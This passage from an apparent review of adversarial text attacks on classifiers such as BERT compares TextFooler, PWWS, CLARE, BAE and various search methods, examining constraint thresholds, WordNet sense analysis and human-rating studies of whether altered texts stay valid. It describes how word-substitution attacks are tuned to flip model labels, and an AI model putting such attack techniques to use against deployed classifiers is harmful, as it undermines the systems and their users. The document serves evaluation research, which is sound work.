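Similarity scores also aren't comparable across papers. On AG News, TextFooler's texts scored 0.57 with 22% of words changed in Jin and colleagues' tests, and 0.69 with 23% changed in Li and colleagues' tests. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* reports a score of 0.88 for PWWS with 20% changed. The WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses may be somewhat closer in meaning, but differences in how the software computes the score probably also contribute to the gap.

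Perplexity has a different weakness, which is that it penalises rare words even when they are correct. "The nurse called the physician" may well have a higher perplexity than "The nurse called the police", although only "physician" preserves the meaning of "doctor". The size of the penalty depends on the length of the text. If a new word is 1,000 times less probable than the old one and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of

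1,000^(1/n),

where n is the number of words. This doubles the perplexity of a ten-word review but raises that of a 46-word news story by only 16%. The measure also favours attacks that use language models. CLARE and BERT-Attack choose words that one language model finds likely, and another language model then grades them.

The modification rate also depends on text length. TextFooler's rate is lower on IMDB (6.1%) than on MR (16.7%), but it changes more words per review, about 13 in an average IMDB review compared with three in an average MR review.

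Some recent work uses large language models as judges. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that cosine similarity can mislead and has a language model score how similar each altered text is to the original. The same model's score is used as a filter during the attack, so the evaluation is still circular. The scores are also noisy. On two datasets, GPT-4o's success rate rose slightly when the similarity threshold increased from 5 to 7, although a stricter filter should not raise it. The paper attributes this to variation in the model's answers.

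*RL-ATTACK* (2026), which attacks both classifiers and question-answering systems, still uses the Universal Sentence Encoder and the share of changed tokens so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. *LBA* (2026), on a label-only attack, keeps those measures along with GPT-2 perplexity and grammar errors, and has GPT-4o rate how consistent and understandable the altered texts are.

*LBA* also partly allows for averages that cover only successful attacks, by leaving a method out of the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20 points below the others'. That rule would exclude TextFooler with GPT-2 from Li and colleagues' AG News comparison, where its quality scores are averaged over 23.1% of the texts and CLARE's over 79.1%. An attack that flips 60% of texts could still be compared with one that flips 79%.

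## Experiments that hold the constraints or the search fixed

One attack can flip more labels than another because it searches better or because its constraints allow worse edits. TextFooler and the genetic attack differ in both respects, so explaining a gap in their success requires changing one while holding the other fixed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues first tightened TextFooler's constraints while keeping its search, then changed the search while keeping the constraints.

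### Four requirements for an altered text

Morris and colleagues first set out four requirements that an attack may have to meet, and illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | Version that violates it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | It names a different season |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | The verb form is wrong |
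| Overlap | "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" | Too many characters differ |
| Not arousing suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | "Gonna" is too modern for the line |

An attack's purpose determines which requirements it must meet. A plagiarised essay has to be grammatical to be useful, but people who download an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the right label too. But if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label.

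### How TextFooler and the genetic attack measured up

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on three review datasets (IMDB, Yelp and MR) and the genetic attack against a recurrent network on IMDB. They drew 100 successful adversarial texts at random for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per text from online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

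The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. On average, only about five of the ten workers gave a text its most common rating, so a single text's score is rough.

The wording of the question probably matters. Jin and colleagues asked their judges whether an altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

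They suggest that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because it tests the similarity of whole sentences. This is plausible because the genetic attack requires closer synonyms and still did worse. But the two attacks also had different targets, so this part of the study doesn't isolate the cause.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. (The paper's abstract gives 38%, which matches TextFooler's average rate over five datasets, two of them entailment tasks.) People rarely make some of these errors. The originals contained 20 cases of "a" before a word that LanguageTool classified as a plural, and the altered texts contained 294, including "a grates, lanky flick".

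To test whether readers would suspect an alteration, Morris and colleagues mixed original and altered MR reviews and asked workers to label each one as original or altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labeled 43% of the altered reviews as original.

### Fitting the thresholds to readers' judgements

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds at which readers would agree that the meaning had survived.

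1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the average answers at each level of cosine similarity, they chose a minimum of 0.9 for the old and new word.
2. With that minimum in place, they generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the meaning was the same.

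The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method but applies both thresholds and rejects any edit that adds a grammatical error detected by LanguageTool. The word threshold is much stricter than the 0.5 that Morris and colleagues give for TextFooler, and allows an angle of at most about 26° between two word vectors. The sentence thresholds are harder to compare, because TFAdjusted's 0.98 applies to vectors from a BERT-based encoder, while TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder.

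The table gives the results against BERT. Morris and colleagues didn't collect ratings for the two entailment datasets.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Fall in points | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
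| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | – | – |

According to the paper's abstract, success drops by over 70 percentage points, and according to its introduction, it goes from over 80% to under 20%. Both statements are true of all five datasets. "Over 70" is cautious, because success fell by less than 80 points only on IMDB and MR. TextFooler kept between 6% and 16% of its original success rate.

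The texts also became harder to spot, and workers were now right 58.8% of the time. On Yelp, the average rating was still slightly below 4.

These success rates don't measure how many of TextFooler's outputs were valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that thresholds chosen from average ratings also discard substitutions that readers would have accepted. Morris and colleagues' random sample of ten attacks on MR seems to support this. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten texts and TFAdjusted on one. Of the attacks that succeeded only with TextFooler, one changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism, so the stricter TFAdjusted was right to reject it. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept.

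Morris and colleagues also removed TFAdjusted's constraints one at a time. On IMDB, the success rate rose from 13.9% to 15.0% without the grammar check, to 45.0% without the sentence threshold and to 87.1% without the word threshold. The last figure is higher than TextFooler's 85.0%, even though the sentence similarity threshold was still 0.98. Even a very strict sentence threshold evidently does little to limit attacks on long reviews. On the much shorter MR reviews, removing the word threshold raised the success rate only to 52.9%.

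From 9,595 MR training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data and found no significant change in how well the classifier resisted either attack.

### The genetic search under equal constraints

For the second comparison, Morris and colleagues combined each attack's search with the same constraints and attacked BERT on MR.

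| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, although the published success rates had suggested the opposite. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. The genetic search led by only 1.4 or 3.9 points, depending on the constraints, and TextFooler's search takes much less computation. Changing the constraints altered the success rate by more than 80 points.

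The 3.9-point lead is also smaller than an unexplained 4.5-point difference within the paper, which gives TextFooler's success on MR as 86.6% in one table and 91.1% in another. The genetic search succeeded more often without producing worse texts, at least under the strict constraints, where workers rated its outputs 4.11 and the greedy search's 4.06.

### What a better search gains, and what it costs

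Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to more searches and more sources of words. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and every search had to choose from the same permitted edits. Those edits came from one of three sources:

- neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, with a minimum cosine of 0.9 between the words;
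- HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning;
- WordNet synonyms.

In all three cases, the substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original text. For HowNet and WordNet, Yoo and colleagues did not test how close each substitute was to the word it replaced, because they assumed a curated database would supply close enough substitutes.

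The searches that take the least computation rank the words once and then work down the list, as TextFooler does. A full greedy search tests every candidate for every unchanged word before each edit. Beam search does the same but keeps several partly edited texts at each step, up to eight in these experiments. Particle swarm optimisation, like the genetic attack, works on 60 versions of a text at once, and mixes each with the best versions found so far.

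For a text of 20 words with ten candidates each, the ranked search needs at most 221 queries, as calculated earlier. The full greedy search needs up to 10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100, and a beam search of width eight needs up to about 15,400. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for the ranked search, and to the square of the length for the other two.

The table shows results against BERT on Yelp with no query limit. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

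| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9%; 61 | 72.3%; 279 | 53.9%; 118 |
| Ranked by deletion (TextFooler) | 33.7%; 189 | 91.9%; 364 | 54.3%; 238 |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 35.3%; 259 | 95.1%; 1,300 | 58.2%; 395 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%; 810 | 93.2%; 3,668 | 63.2%; 1,480 |
| Beam of eight | 42.7%; 5,546 | 95.6%; 19,810 | 67.3%; 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6%; 5,098 | 89.3%; 11,015 | 62.1%; 8,257 |
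| Particle swarm | 47.2%; 20,279 | 96.6%; 62,346 | 74.9%; 28,971 |

With embeddings, replacing TextFooler's search with a particle swarm gains 13.5 points but takes 107 times as many queries. Keeping TextFooler's search and switching from embeddings to HowNet gains 58 points and takes about twice as many queries. The choice of permitted edits again matters more than the search, though the search still matters considerably on long reviews. On MR and SNLI, with embeddings, the best and worst searches were less than five points apart.

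The genetic search did better than TextFooler's search with embeddings and WordNet but worse with HowNet, so its advantage in the earlier experiment doesn't hold for every source of substitutes. Yoo and colleagues consider it generally worse than beam search, because it usually needs more queries and succeeds less often.

Yoo and colleagues also found that ranking the words helped less than it had in Jin and colleagues' experiment. With WordNet, random order did almost as well as TextFooler's ranking. Jin and colleagues had allowed both versions to change the same share of words, while Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue until it had tried every word. Extra edits made up for the poor choice of words, with the random version changing 11.2% of the words and the ranked version 9.4%.

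A good search can therefore improve the texts as well as the success rate. Yoo and colleagues checked this on texts that every search had flipped, so the averages are comparable. With embeddings on Yelp, beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2% of the words and raised perplexity by 20%, compared with 6.9% and 47% for TextFooler's search.

When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries, the ranked searches led on Yelp and MR at low limits, and the full greedy and beam searches overtook them as the limit rose. Random order did best at the lowest limits, because ranking by deletion uses one query per word before the attack tries any substitutes. *BufferSearch* (2023), a paper on a later search method, also reports tests under fixed limits, from 30 to 750 queries per text on MR and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp.

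### How little there is to search

A strict constraint can leave so few edits that the choice of search hardly matters. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that a word in the counter-fitted embeddings has on average 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They added random baselines to Yoo and colleagues' set-up and varied the thresholds for word and text similarity together. The table gives success rates against BERT on MR.

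| Search | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitutes, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Random substitutes, repeated passes | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9, repeated random substitution matches TextFooler's search with half the queries (15 instead of 30). Without constraints, nearly every method succeeds. The searches differ most at 0.7, where there is enough choice for a good search to help but the attack can still fail. A ranking of searches at one threshold may not hold at another.

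Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict, and the benchmark tasks too easy, for meaningful research on search methods. The 0.9 threshold was chosen to preserve meaning, and their conclusion doesn't show that it is too strict for that purpose. The two aims conflict because search methods differ most at thresholds where readers are less likely to accept the substitutes.

### Holding the damage fixed

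In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) held the damage equal instead of the constraints. They tuned TextFooler and five white-box attacks until each had lowered a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, and then compared the texts. On short Yelp reviews, TextFooler's average sentence similarity fell from 0.89 when it left a recurrent network 86.5% accurate to 0.84 at 73.6% accuracy. For HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose words, similarity fell from 0.67 at 92.5% accuracy to 0.38 at 75.3%. Text quality generally declined as the attacks grew stronger, so a fair comparison needs either equal constraints or equal damage.

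### Language-model substitutes and newer classifiers

Morris et al., Yoo et al. and Berger et al. tested only attacks that replace words with entries from embeddings or a dictionary, not insertion, merging or a masked language model's infills. We therefore can't tell from their results whether CLARE's lead comes from its search, its wider range of edits or its constraints.

Hauser and colleagues come closest to such a test. They attacked BERT again with PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, this time requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between each original word and its replacement, the threshold they attribute to TextFooler.

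| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with minimum | Yelp, original | Yelp, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Even this fairly lenient threshold removed most of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News and nearly all of BAE's on both datasets. But the test favours TextFooler, because it draws its substitutes from the same vectors that the test uses. The test would probably reject a substitute that is right only in context, such as "Qualcomm" for "chipmaker" in CLARE's news story. It also can't be applied to an inserted word, because there is no original word to compare it with.

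The targets in all these experiments were BERT and older networks, classifying English reviews, news stories and short entailment problems. A newer classifier might be better at resisting only the loose edits, or only the strict ones, so the fall from TextFooler to TFAdjusted may be a different size for it.

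## What the substituted words mean

Stricter constraints removed most of TextFooler's successes, which suggests that many of them depended on poor substitutes. In *How Far Are We from Real Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee used WordNet to classify how each substitute related to the word it replaced, and tested whether the usual constraints reject bad substitutes. They published a revised version in 2023 as *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*

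### Right sense, wrong sense and other forms

Chiang and Lee explain their categories with the film review "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, one sense of "recommend" is to express a good opinion of something, and the only synonym for that sense is "commend". Another sense is to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate".

- A matched-sense substitution uses a synonym for the sense that the word has in the text. "I highly commend it" is an example.
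- A mismatched-sense substitution uses a synonym for some other sense, as in "I highly urge it".
- A morphological substitution uses another form of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation".

Chiang and Lee accept only matched-sense substitutions as valid. They consider that morphological substitutions keep the meaning but mostly break the grammar. This standard is stricter than requiring only that the correct label stay the same. For example, "I highly urge it" is poor English, but most readers would still take the review as positive.

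### The words that PWWS used

Chiang and Lee's first experiment used a public collection of attacks on AG News that KiYoon Yoo and colleagues (not the team that compared search methods) had generated with TextAttack. In that collection, PWWS, which replaces a word with WordNet synonyms for any of its senses, had flipped 57% of BERT's labels. Its 4,140 adversarial examples contained 26,600 replaced words, or about six per story.

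Chiang and Lee used NLTK, a software library for language processing, to guess the sense of each original word, then checked which sense the substitute belonged to. They found that 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word in that sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the original word.

They printed the first and last successful attacks in the collection to avoid picking examples that suited their argument. In the first, the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", which makes no sense. In the last, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and a poisoned politician's "blood", which a scientist analysed, became "lineage". These two substitutes have the wrong sense, but a reader would probably still classify the story as world news.

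Each story has about six changes, so few of the 4,140 texts can contain only substitutes with the right sense. We can't tell how much the search contributes to the wrong-sense substitutions, because Chiang and Lee didn't measure how often a word drawn at random from the same WordNet lists would have had the right sense.

### Thirty candidates for each word

The second experiment concerned the candidates that an attack can choose from. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and generated 30 candidates for each from three sources. These were the nearest counter-fitted embeddings, BERT's infills with the word masked, and BERT's "reconstruction", which means its predictions for that position when the word stays visible. (They attribute infilling to BERT-Attack and reconstruction to BAE, but the papers that introduced the two attacks describe the reverse.)

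The table gives the average number of right-sense synonyms among the 30 candidates, using figures from the revised version. The examples come from a story headlined "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight".

| Source | Right-sense synonyms in 30 | Some candidates for "private" | Some candidates for "team" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | personal, clandestine, soldier | squad, appliance, computers |
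| BERT infilling | 0.08 | google, ukrainian, from | company, helicopter, charity |
| BERT reconstruction | 0.14 | independent, public, facebook | crew, firm, boat |

In the first draft, the figure for infilling was 0.6, which is much higher but still less than one word in 30. Wrong-sense synonyms outnumbered right-sense ones, and each list contained about one other form of the original word. BERT's lists occasionally included an antonym, such as "public" for "private". Most candidates from all three sources had none of these relations to the original word, and Chiang and Lee classified them as "others".

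### From the candidate list to the finished text

A candidate list contains the words an attack could substitute, before the constraints remove some and the search chooses one. The constraints should increase the share of words that preserve the original meaning, but the search may reduce it.

In their appendix, Chiang and Lee also classify the words that four attacks actually used against BERT on AG News. They sort the same 26,600 PWWS substitutes slightly differently there than in the main text, with a separate "others" category, but about three-quarters still match the wrong sense of the original word.

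| Attack | Replaced words | Right sense | Wrong sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 26,600 | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| TFAdjusted | 1,227 | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

Right-sense synonyms made up 0.7% of the candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and 0.8% of the words that TextFooler used, so its constraints and search together barely changed the share. The comparison is rough because TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours rather than 30.

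TextFooler's final version of the spaceflight headline was "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". "Privy" was on the embedding list for "private" and "remit" was on the list for "team", and both passed every filter.

The pattern was similar for other targets. Between 70% and 75% of PWWS's substitutes were in the wrong sense, whether it attacked BERT, RoBERTa or either of two older networks. On two sets of film reviews, about 90% of TextFooler's substitutes again fell under "others".

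### What the constraints let through

Chiang and Lee tested three common constraints separately. The first is a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. Random words had similarities around 0, so TextFooler's threshold of 0.5 would reject most of them. But right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms had similar ranges of scores, because each word has only one vector for all its senses. The threshold would also reject many right-sense synonyms.

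Other forms of the original word scored highest, so they are the most likely to pass a strict threshold. This probably explains why they make up 43% of the words used by TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler. In one of its adversarial examples, the last word of "turmoil in world oil market" becomes "marketed", and "Recall Vote" becomes "Recall Voted". The meaning is still clear, so readers could well agree that it survived, but these edits mainly test how the classifier handles bad grammar.

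TextFooler's final substitutions suggest that antonyms are a minor problem for it. It used none against BERT and two among roughly 50,000 substitutes against RoBERTa. In the first draft of Chiang and Lee's paper, antonyms seemed about as close to the original word as synonyms were, which would be surprising for counter-fitted vectors because they are meant to keep antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee note in the revised version that they corrected the antonym result.

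The second constraint is sentence similarity. For this test, Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each story with words from a single category and compared the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder and a window of 15 words. The average score fell with each replacement, but the categories were hard to tell apart:

- Texts with antonyms scored about the same as texts with synonyms.
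- Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms scored equally well.
- Texts with random common words still scored roughly 0.80 or more on average.

CLARE's minimum similarity score is 0.7, which alone would let through many texts containing random common words, so CLARE relies on its minimum infill probability to exclude most of the nonsense. TextFooler's minimum of about 0.88 is stricter, but the scores for different categories overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate good substitutes from bad ones.

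Comparing whole stories instead of windows raised the scores further. Two encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better on average. Chiang and Lee report, however, that one of them still couldn't separate the senses well. Two newer general-purpose encoders did no better than the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The third constraint is TFAdjusted's grammar checker, LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news stories in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed verbs to incorrect forms, as in "IBM to hires even more new workers". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per story, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. Even if every reported error was one of these verbs, LanguageTool missed about 78% of them.

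TFAdjusted, the stricter attack, already had a low success rate in the earlier comparison with TextFooler. Given this result, some of its successes probably depend on grammatical errors that its checker was supposed to catch.

### WordNet as the judge

Chiang and Lee used software and a dictionary to classify the substitutes, and both introduce errors. NLTK's built-in method guesses a word's sense by choosing the dictionary definition that shares the most words with the surrounding text, and a short news story has few words to match. If the method found the right sense only half the time, and its errors never picked the substitute's sense, a true share of 40% right-sense synonyms would appear as 20%. Errors can also inflate the share, so the 20.2% is an estimate with an unknown margin of error.

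WordNet's senses can also be too fine for this purpose. In *What Substitutes Tell Us*, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014) asked online workers to replace 15,629 words in news and fiction without changing the meaning. They matched each set of answers for a noun or verb to the WordNet sense that fitted it best. Among the answers closely related to the original word in WordNet, 20–25% belonged to a different sense. People also produce some apparent mismatches, then, but far fewer than the roughly 75% found for PWWS. The two figures come from different procedures, so only the large gap between them is informative.

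The "others" category is a weaker basis for criticism. Chiang and Lee argue that a word outside WordNet's synonym sets is unlikely to preserve the meaning. But only 9.4% of the substitutes that Kremer and colleagues collected were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any sense, and 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of the relations to it that the researchers checked for. Most of the remainder were broader or narrower terms.

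Many of these unrelated words suited one particular context. For "charge" meaning a person in someone's care, workers wrote "protégé" in one sentence and "underling" in another. Kremer and colleagues checked 1,398 substitutes for ten words by hand and judged only 2.7% to be wrong.

The share of substitutes that are WordNet synonyms is a poor measure of an attack's quality. PWWS has the highest share, at 89%, compared with 9% for human writers and 4% for TextFooler, but its substitutions in the peptide headline were bad. The large "others" share in TextFooler's output therefore doesn't prove that its substitutes are bad, although "Lanza Timeline" is plainly a bad substitute for "Launch Date".

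The number of acceptable substitutes also depends on what the judges are asked. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) asked people whether they would use a given substitute if they had written the sentence. For 75.7% of the substitutes rejudged from Kremer and colleagues' collection, a majority said no. Of about 61 candidates per word, mostly from a thesaurus, only 4.1 were acceptable on average. Good substitutes are scarce even in a carefully edited thesaurus, so an attack that tries dozens of candidates per word will mostly try bad ones.

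Language models score higher when their suggestions are compared with human substitutes instead of WordNet synonyms. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022) reports that when BERT was given the original word, its first suggestion matched one of the human substitutes in Kremer and colleagues' collection 42.6% of the time. This is compatible with the average of 0.14 right-sense synonyms in 30 candidates, because the first suggestion is usually better than the thirtieth, people accept words that WordNet doesn't list, and the sentences come from different sources. Chiang and Lee's figures for BERT probably understate how many usable words it proposes.

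Lee and colleagues also tested BERT with the word to be replaced masked and with it visible. They gave its first ten suggestions a score from 0 to 100, based on how many were acceptable and how many of the acceptable words they included. BERT scored 10.7 with the word masked and 15.7 with it visible. When they ignored suggestions that nobody had judged, the scores were nearly equal, at 30.9 and 31.7.

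A substitute can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Replacing the name of one football club with another makes a report false, but the report is still about sport. One of TextFooler's adversarial examples turns "arthritis patients in Singapore" into "bursitis patients in Malaysia", which is a different claim about the same kind of subject. For topic labels, the share of right-sense synonyms therefore probably understates the share of valid adversarial examples. Sentiment labels change more easily, and replacing "good" with "edible" can be enough.

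### What the counts can say about CLARE

Chiang and Lee list CLARE's constraints but don't classify the words it used. Their infilling result is the closest evidence, but it applies only to CLARE's Replace action, and even there the candidate words differ. Chiang and Lee always took 30 words from BERT, however improbable the last ones were, while CLARE takes words from RoBERTa and drops the improbable ones. CLARE also chooses which positions to change, whereas the 30-word lists are for words that TextFooler had chosen to replace.

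Insert and Merge don't fit the categories, because an inserted word replaces nothing and a merger such as "Qualcomm" for "the chipmaker" may be right only in its context. Judging such edits requires reading the whole altered text.

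## What human readers make of the altered texts

Counts of right-sense synonyms, such as Chiang and Lee's, describe single words, so researchers have to ask people whether a whole text still deserves its label. They have asked readers which label a text deserves, whether it means the same as the original, and whether it looks as if someone has tampered with it. Only the answer about the label determines whether an adversarial example is valid.

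The three answers can differ. The first example below comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of adversarial examples that human readers checked. The next two come from CLARE, and the last is the familiar case of "good" and "bad". The answers are those most readers would probably give, not survey results.

| Original | Altered version | Same label? | Same meaning? | Looks tampered with? |
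|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film is "far less funny than the original" | "far smaller funny than the original" | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| A baseball report begins "LOS ANGELES" | It begins "Milwaukee NEXT" | Yes | No | Yes |
| In a favourable review, the fact that a waitress was new "did not impact our service" | It "did not enhance our service" | Yes | No | No |
| "The food was good" | "The food was bad" | No | No | No |

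### Whether the label survives

Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 300 AG News stories that both CLARE and TextFooler had altered successfully. Five workers assigned each altered story to one of the four topics. Their answers matched the original label 68.0% of the time for CLARE and 70.1% for TextFooler, each with a margin of about 2.5 points.

Workers matched the official label on only 71% of the unaltered stories, which Li and colleagues attribute to overlapping topics such as business and science/technology. Agreement was three points lower on stories altered by CLARE and one point lower on those altered by TextFooler, so the roughly 30% disagreement on altered stories does not mean that 30% of the adversarial examples are invalid.

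A rough calculation shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose workers match an intact label 71% of the time, and still choose the old label 10% of the time when an edit has changed the right one. If c is the share of texts whose right label changed, then

0.71 − 0.61c = 0.68,

which gives c ≈ 5%, not 32%. The margin of error around 68.0% allows anything from about 1% to 9%. Some changes may also cancel out, because an edit can push an ambiguous story towards its official topic as well as away from it. And the sample leaves out the stories that only CLARE could flip, which probably needed more editing.

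CLARE did much worse on sentiment. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. The originals came from three collections of film and business reviews, and nine TextAttack recipes produced the altered versions to fool DistilBERT. Each participant saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled the sentiment, rated the clarity and said whether a computer had altered the text. They then saw four more altered texts, first with the number of changed words and later beside the originals.

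The table includes two more substitution attacks, Kuleshov and IGA. The genetic attack is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' method, and the particle swarm attack takes its substitute words from HowNet. The scores for clarity and preservation of meaning are average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Attack | Right sentiment label | Judged computer-altered | Altered words found, number known | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
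|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
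| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that participants gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label. Participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%. For TextFooler, the difference from the originals wasn't statistically significant.

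For CLARE and BAE, readers did little better than guessing between two labels. If CLARE's edits either left the sentiment intact or fully reversed it, the readers' score of 55.4% would mean that about 43% of the texts were reversed. If the edits instead made some texts so ambiguous that readers guessed, about 86% would be ambiguous. The edits probably did some of both, but either way, many of these CLARE texts were not valid adversarial examples.

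The ranking is consistent with how the attacks choose replacement words. TextFooler and the genetic attack, which use counter-fitted embeddings, scored far above CLARE and BAE, which fill masked gaps. BERT-Attack, which leaves the original word visible to the language model, scored in between.

The survey may somewhat overstate CLARE's faults. TextAttack's recipe skips the similarity test for texts of fewer than 15 words, and the researchers deliberately sampled texts with up to 40% of their words changed. Only 22 of the 195 answers about CLARE's labels concerned texts with at most 10% of their words changed, whereas CLARE changed 10.3% of words on average in Li and colleagues' tests on Yelp. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and a text's validity, so heavy editing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

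### Whether the meaning survives

Li and colleagues asked workers which of two altered versions of each story was closer in meaning to the original. The workers chose CLARE's version in 56.1% of answers and TextFooler's in 15.8%, and were neutral in the remaining 28.1%. They were told to ignore differences in names and numbers, so an edit such as replacing "Los Angeles" with "Milwaukee" should not have counted against an attack. TextFooler also changes names, so it isn't clear which attack gained more from this rule.

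Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants saw each altered text beside its original and gave the opposite ranking. CLARE scored 1.70 and TextFooler 2.47, on a scale where 2 meant that the text preserved the meaning "somehow" and 3 "almost". The results probably differ partly because of the amount of editing. In the earlier comparison on AG News, CLARE changed 6% of the words and TextFooler 23%. In the later survey, the average shares were much closer, at roughly 19% and 24%. CLARE's individual edits may therefore do more damage than TextFooler's, even though its finished texts can stay closer to the original because it needs fewer edits. The change from news to reviews may also have contributed to the difference in results.

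Hauser and colleagues reached the most severe verdict on meaning. They showed workers 100 individual substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT, with some surrounding text. Five workers rated how far they agreed that each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

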